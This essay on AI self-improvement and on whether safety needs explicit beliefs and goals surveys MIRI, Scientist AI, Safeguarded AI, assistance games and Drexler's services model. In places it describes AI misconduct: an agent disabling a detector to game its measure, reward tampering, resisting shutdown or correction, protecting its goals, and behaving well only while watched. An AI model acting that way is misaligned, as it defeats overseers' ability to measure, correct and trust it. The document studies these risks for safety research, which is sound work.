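AI companies use the AI they already have to help build better AI. Yampolskiy called this kind of joint work by people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, as opposed to a system making all the changes itself. In 2015 he knew of no working software that kept getting better at improving itself.

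Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs, scores the results with an evaluation function that its users supply, and keeps promising programs for further changes. It found a way to speed up part of the calculations for training Gemini, the family of models it uses, which reduced training time by about 1%. The values in this loop are partly explicit, in the evaluation function, but people decided that faster training was worth pursuing.

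Nate Soares, who worked on Vingean reflection with Benja Fallenstein, explained in 2022 why recursive self-improvement had become less important to his arguments. He still thought that a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed people. But he had come to think that people might "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it did much to improve itself. He also expected self-improvement to be easier to start in a cleanly designed system than in a huge, opaque network, and AI development was heading towards such networks.

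Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought this still missed part of the disagreement. He expected AI to contribute to AI research around the time it became useful for other work, and to speed up research slightly before speeding it up dramatically. On either view, early self-improvement need not involve a program that has a clearly stated goal and rewrites its own source code. The important systems may be trained networks whose probabilities and values, if they have any, are hard to find.

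Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how much Claude contributes to the company's AI development. It reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

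The first figure shows who wrote the code, but not who decided it was worth writing or keeping. The second comes closer to measuring control over the research, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a model tends to overrate the independence of its own work, a higher figure could partly reflect that bias.

In such a loop, a language model may propose an experiment and write the code, a benchmark may score the result, and a researcher may decide whether the benchmark measured the right thing. To decide this, the researcher judges how likely the score is to mislead and how much damage a mistake could do, even if nobody writes down a number. The run that scored over 1,000% and the agent that removed its markers both did very well by their measures, and people had to recognise that the measures had failed.

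## Arguments that safety requires explicit beliefs and goals

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code without a general utility function, but it relied on people to notice that one of its agents had merely disabled a detector. A self-improving system can work and still be unsafe, because nobody can tell what it is really optimising. One proposed remedy is a theory of belief and choice that helps developers understand their systems. A stronger remedy is for the system to store its beliefs and goals where people can read and correct them.

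### A theory for the designers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research non-profit that employed Yudkowsky and Soares, argued mainly that developers need the theory. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein claimed that building an aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, requires theory that building a misaligned one does not. Their claim allows that trial and error could produce a powerful system.

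Soares explained the institute's reasons in *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015). One of his examples was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used none of the available capacitors. It used the tracks on the board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility. Soares concluded that testing is essential, but that developers must also understand why a search should find only acceptable solutions.

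MIRI looked for gaps in that understanding by asking which problems would remain even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. If an indestructible box gave out scores, a program could consider every hypothesis about the box up to some limit of complexity, favour the simple ones that fit its observations, and take the actions with the highest predicted scores. It could use the predictions without examining how each hypothesis described the box. But if the program could open the box, its best plan would probably be to do so and tamper with the score.

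A program designed to maximize diamonds instead of a score has to find the carbon atoms in its predictions, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, even for an arbitrarily large computer. This is an argument for explicit beliefs, because the part of the system that ranks outcomes must find diamonds in the world model. However, Soares did not expect modelling, prediction and ranking to be cleanly separate in a real system.

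In general, he wrote, the point of a formal theory "is not to run the resulting algorithms". In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching all possible continuations. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion decades later, did not search them all, but its builders relied on the same concepts. Probability theory is useful in a similar way. Suppose a self-improving system never tests patches from one trusted tool, which amounts to assigning zero probability to their being broken. By Bayes' rule, a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An engineer who knows this can see why never testing those patches is dangerous, even though the system contains no probabilities.

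Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made the same point in *Comment on decision theory* (2018). He denied that the aim was to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He noted that evolution produced human reasoners without understanding probability, but thought that developers who worked this way would lack the understanding to guide their work. He compared AI developers to rocket engineers, whose work looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity but is much easier if they know the law.

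Replying to Bensinger's comment, gsastry suggested a different comparison: the Carnot engine, an ideal engine whose efficiency no real heat engine can exceed. Engineers can use that limit without building thermodynamics into the engine. In the same discussion, Shah doubted that reasoning has an equivalent ideal, or that researchers would find one in time to use it.

The available theory also fits self-improving systems badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail. A system that rewrites itself is part of the world it reasons about, and its model has to fit inside that world.

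MIRI sometimes asked for more than understanding. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* expresses a preference for "precisely specified decision algorithms" over genetic algorithms, so that people can see why a system behaves as it does. This comes close to the architecture claim. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different arguments for MIRI's research:

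- It has some useful by-products for safety.
- It makes researchers less confused about agency.
- It could produce a theory precise enough to build an agent from.
- It could produce a theory that predicts what any agent will do, whatever its design.

Only the plan to build an agent from the theory would require the theory in the code.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, assessed this research. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that existing ideals of reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that developers should worry if they had no account of what an advanced system was doing. But he put the chance that MIRI's approach would significantly help to build aligned AI at about 20%, even if the work reached maturity and researchers did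 little else on alignment. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after allowing for other approaches.

Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to the first advanced systems. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs all computable hypotheses and maximises expected reward. AIXI had inspired some researchers, but as far as Dewey knew, it had not been applicable to real systems. One can describe a neural network as a rough approximation of such an ideal, but the description may be useless for finding out how the network could fail.

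Dewey also gave weight to the opinions of other researchers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reports that four of the organisation's advisers and eight outside experts had assessed recent MIRI papers. Dewey took their generally unfavourable reviews as evidence against the approach, though he allowed that MIRI's unusual way of presenting its work might partly explain them.

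Dewey was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system could also check with people when it was unsure, and no one would first have to formalise good reasoning. He nevertheless supported continued funding for MIRI's approach, partly because few others were likely to pursue it.

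Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the example of Bayesian methods, which help engineers justify and improve practical algorithms. He also compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about text strings in the programming language C that still causes security flaws.

The most capable AI systems built since 2017 are trained networks, which supports Dewey's doubt about applicability. This doesn't resolve MIRI's worry, since developers still understand these networks poorly.

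### Ngo and Yudkowsky

MIRI's theory might also matter because powerful systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers whether or not anyone designs them to. In 2021 Yudkowsky defended a view like this in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. They called the property consequentialism, meaning roughly that a system chooses actions based on their outcomes.

Ngo and Yudkowsky first discussed self-improvement. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too heavily on an abstract idea of optimisation applied to itself, and that the arguments about consequentialism might have the same fault. Yudkowsky conceded that he had failed to foresee how far AI could advance through large amounts of computation, but denied that this refuted his argument, which was about how AI could go much further once it was already highly capable. Ngo answered that such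 an argument leads to a wrong forecast if it depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else will matter first, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

Yudkowsky holds that anything that gives relative weights to possible "paths through time" when it plans is using expected utility. He denies that anyone has to put "spoken numbers on outcomes". A person who refuses money for the sake of honour may be following a rule that evolution or experience selected for its results. The person needn't know why the rule works, just as someone counting sheep needn't know why 2 + 2 = 4.

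Ngo asked what this theory had successfully predicted, and suggested economics as a possible source of evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence, because evolution had shaped humans for life on the savannah, yet they reached the moon. He inferred that planning has a simple underlying structure that works far outside the conditions that produced it.

The Apollo programme is good evidence that abilities can generalise a long way, but weaker evidence that the ability consists of maximising expected utility. Hundreds of thousands of people with different tasks and motives worked on it, and no single mind planned all of it. In a forum comment, Bushnaq gives a more modest reason to describe systems in terms of expected utility, which is that an observer needs a longer utility function to describe a less coherent system. So the theory is more useful for predicting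 some systems than others, but it doesn't describe their internal parts.

If Yudkowsky is right, leaving a utility function out of the code provides no protection. A trained planner could still pursue an objective, and people would have no written function to inspect. But it doesn't follow that writing one down is safe, since that function might be wrong or have no effect on what the system does.

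### Explicit beliefs without goals

One response is to make beliefs explicit and leave out goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain the data and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data and how short it is. An inference machine, which would be a neural network, uses these theories and their probabilities to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

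Suppose two theories fit the record of a patch. One has a probability of 90% and implies a 1% chance of breakage. The other has a probability of 10% and implies an 80% chance. A system that commits itself to the likelier theory estimates the risk at 1% and installs the patch. Averaging over both gives

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 8.9%,

which is above the original break-even point of 7.7%, so the system should reject it.

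Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. They want to remove goal-directedness and restrict affordances to answering questions. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when the evidence doesn't require that preference. For example, a classifier that artificially gives double weight to one class has such a preference, while one that learns to match the frequencies in its data does not.

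People could use a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another system's proposed action when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The values are implicit in the threshold, as in the 7.7% rule for patches, and people have to lower the threshold when the possible loss rises. This design is therefore a safety argument for explicit probabilities, but not for an explicit utility function in the same system.

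A user could also turn such a predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail against this, and add that laws and treaties are also necessary. They require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. For a self-improving system, that means improving the guardrail before, or together with, everything else.

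Progress by late 2026 is mainly theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) deals with the problem that training data contain false claims. If a programmer writes that a patch is safe, the data record only that the programmer wrote this. Whether the patch is safe is a separate statement with its own probability. With enough computation, the predictor's probabilities for observable statements converge to those that Bayes' rule gives. The result for unobservable statements is weaker, in that the predictor can correctly estimate whether the probability lies within a given range, such as below 1%.

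These guarantees depend on computation that a real system may lack and on training that penalises inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* explains that, because of this training, a well-trained Scientist AI should give the same probability whether it answers directly or averages over possible explanations. Ordinary language models, including frontier models, don't get this training, and earlier work found that language models' probability judgments violate even simple rules of probability.

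### An explicit specification, or an explicit cost

Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also makes the requirements explicit. David Dalrymple, who started the programme, and colleagues described the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier checks a proposed action or controller against both.

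For a patch, the specification might require the chance of losing customer data within a year to be below 1 in 10,000. An opaque network could write the patch, as long as the patch came with a proof that it met that bound. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system wouldn't have to prove that the patch was the best use of its time. It wouldn't need a complete utility function either, because a specification can rule out disasters without ranking all other outcomes.

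The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. A proof about Bird and Layzell's circuit would not have covered the radio signal if the model had left out radio waves. The programme has funded work on mathematical languages for models and specifications, tools for checking proofs, and applications in limited domains. Engineers already know most of the relevant physics in such domains, so success there would not show that people can specify everything a general self-improving system might affect.

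Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a different division in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system has a learned world model, an explicit cost for undesirable states, and an actor that looks for actions with a low predicted cost. Part of the cost is fixed so that learning can't change it. The world model can give each possible outcome an "energy" instead of a probability. The energy is low if the outcome fits the situation well.

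Suppose the outcome "the patch works" has an energy of 1 and "the patch breaks the system" an energy of 4. If these are the only outcomes, one can convert the energies into probabilities with

P(breaks) = e^(−4β) / (e^(−β) + e^(−4β)),

where β sets the scale. With β = 1 the result is 4.7%, and with β = 0.5 it is 18%. The ranking of the outcomes is the same, but the first figure favours installing the patch and the second favours rejecting it. LeCun avoids probabilities because normalising them over all possible videos, for example, is intractable. His system can consider several possible futures, but to weigh a rare disaster against a frequent small gain it needs some substitute for their probabilities.

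The method has worked on robots. In 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video, controlled robot arms that picked up and moved objects in unfamiliar laboratories. It chose actions whose predicted results were close to a picture of the goal. These experiments show that a system can plan with an explicit cost, but matching a picture of a cup in the right place is a much simpler objective than protecting people from a self-improving system.

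### Uncertainty about what people want

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the theory of bounded optimality, proposes to make uncertainty about values explicit. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows the utility function. The machine has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and learns from what the person does.

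*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, applies this to a machine that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If U is the person's utility from the action, and switching off is worth 0, the values of acting and of asking are

acting = E[U] and asking = E[max(U, 0)].

The second formula assumes that the person allows the action exactly when U is positive.

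Suppose a patch would save space by deleting old logs. The system assigns a 90% probability that people would value this at 5, and a 10% probability that they need the logs for an audit, in which case the patch is worth −30. Installing it without asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30, or 1.5. If the system asks, people will allow the patch in the first case and stop it in the second, so leaving them in control raises the expected utility by 3, to 4.5.

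People also make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability e in either case, asking is worth

4.5(1 − e) − 3e = 4.5 − 7.5e,

which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. But suppose the system has become 99% sure that people don't need the logs. Acting is now worth 4.65 and asking 4.95 − 5.25e, so asking is better only if people are wrong less than about 5.7% of the time. If the system is certain, asking has no advantage at all, and the smallest delay or risk of error is a reason to avoid it.

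This is acceptable if the system's confidence is justified. If the designers forgot that auditors might need the logs, the system could become certain for bad reasons and resist a correction. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), showed that such errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that even when people are perfectly rational, the system may do better by avoiding shutdown if they can't see everything it sees.

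The rule "always ask before deleting logs" would also protect the auditors, and it would need no probabilities. Explicit uncertainty is more useful in cases that nobody wrote a rule for, and it lets the system work out when it has learned enough to stop asking. But it is difficult to compute for realistic tasks. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, introduced AssistanceZero, which predicts a person's actions and goals, and plans while uncertain about them. It helped people build houses in Minecraft, where the goal was one of more than 10^400 possible structures. This is progress on the computation, but a house in a game has a clear final form, unlike most human values.

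### Safety without a central goal

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that safety doesn't require a single explicit goal, because advanced AI needn't be a single agent. He described a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. AI development is itself a set of such tasks, so one service could propose new algorithms, another could test them and a third could look for security flaws, while people decided which products to build. The collection would improve itself, but no program in it would have a utility function covering the world.

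On this view, developers never write the worrying goal because the system doesn't need it. Replacing a faulty service is also easier than correcting an agent with plans of its own. The random-search design from the LessWrong thread is consistent with this view, since the search, the prover and the benchmark can remain separate programs.

Those who favour an explicit goal can reply that the collection of services still makes trade-offs. Suppose the testing service accepts patches with up to a 1% chance of causing an outage, and the proposing service becomes ten times as productive. If every patch is at that limit and the system installs 1,000 a year instead of 100, the expected number of outages rises from 1 to 10. Every service has met its specification, but nobody decided that the extra speed was worth nine more expected outages a year. A shared, explicit value for outages would expose the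 problem. People could also connect the services in a loop that pursues a goal, as they could with a Scientist AI, and competitors might do so to save time.

However, Drexler's proposal doesn't exclude a shared measure of outages. A monitor could report the total, and people could lower the limit for each patch, without giving any service a general utility function. So the objection supports explicit information about risks and losses more than an explicit goal for the whole system.

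### Mistakes that the system protects

An explicit utility function can also make a mistake harder to correct. If the function in the log example omits the value of audits, the system has a reason to delete the logs. If Omohundro is right that systems will protect their goals, it also has a reason to stop people from adding the missing value. Bengio and colleagues compare a specified goal to a law, which people can obey to the letter while defeating its purpose. A more intelligent system can find such loopholes more easily.

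But leaving the goal implicit doesn't remove the mistake. A network trained on examples without auditors may undervalue logs just as much, and an engineer can't search its weights for a missing line. Whether a system protects its goal from correction depends on its motives and its power to resist, not on whether the goal is written down. Assistance games address the motives by having the system treat the written goal as uncertain. A simpler precaution is to store the goal where people can edit it and the system can't, but this works only as long as the system can't persuade or deceive those people.

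### A label without an effect

People can read a number in a system and still be wrong about what it does. Suppose a system stores "loss from breakage = 60" in a file, but a trained network has learned to ignore the file when choosing patches. An engineer who raises the loss to 600 will assume that the system has become more careful. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly warns that when people ask a trained model to achieve a target, its internal workings may bear little resemblance to caring about that target.

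In a design that calculates 5p − L(1 − p), where p is now the chance that a patch works and L is the loss, the loss does affect the decision because the code uses it. But much of the calculation may still be implicit. If p comes from a learned world model, and the search for patches favours those whose risk the model underestimates, the system will choose dangerous patches even though the formula is explicit and the value of L is correct.

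Engineers can test whether a label affects the system's decisions by changing it, as researchers do when they intervene on a network's activations. If they raise the loss to 600 and the system still accepts patches with a 5% risk, the number in the file isn't controlling the decision. A system that recognises the test might respond correctly only while engineers are watching, so they also need to trace the number through the code or network to the action.
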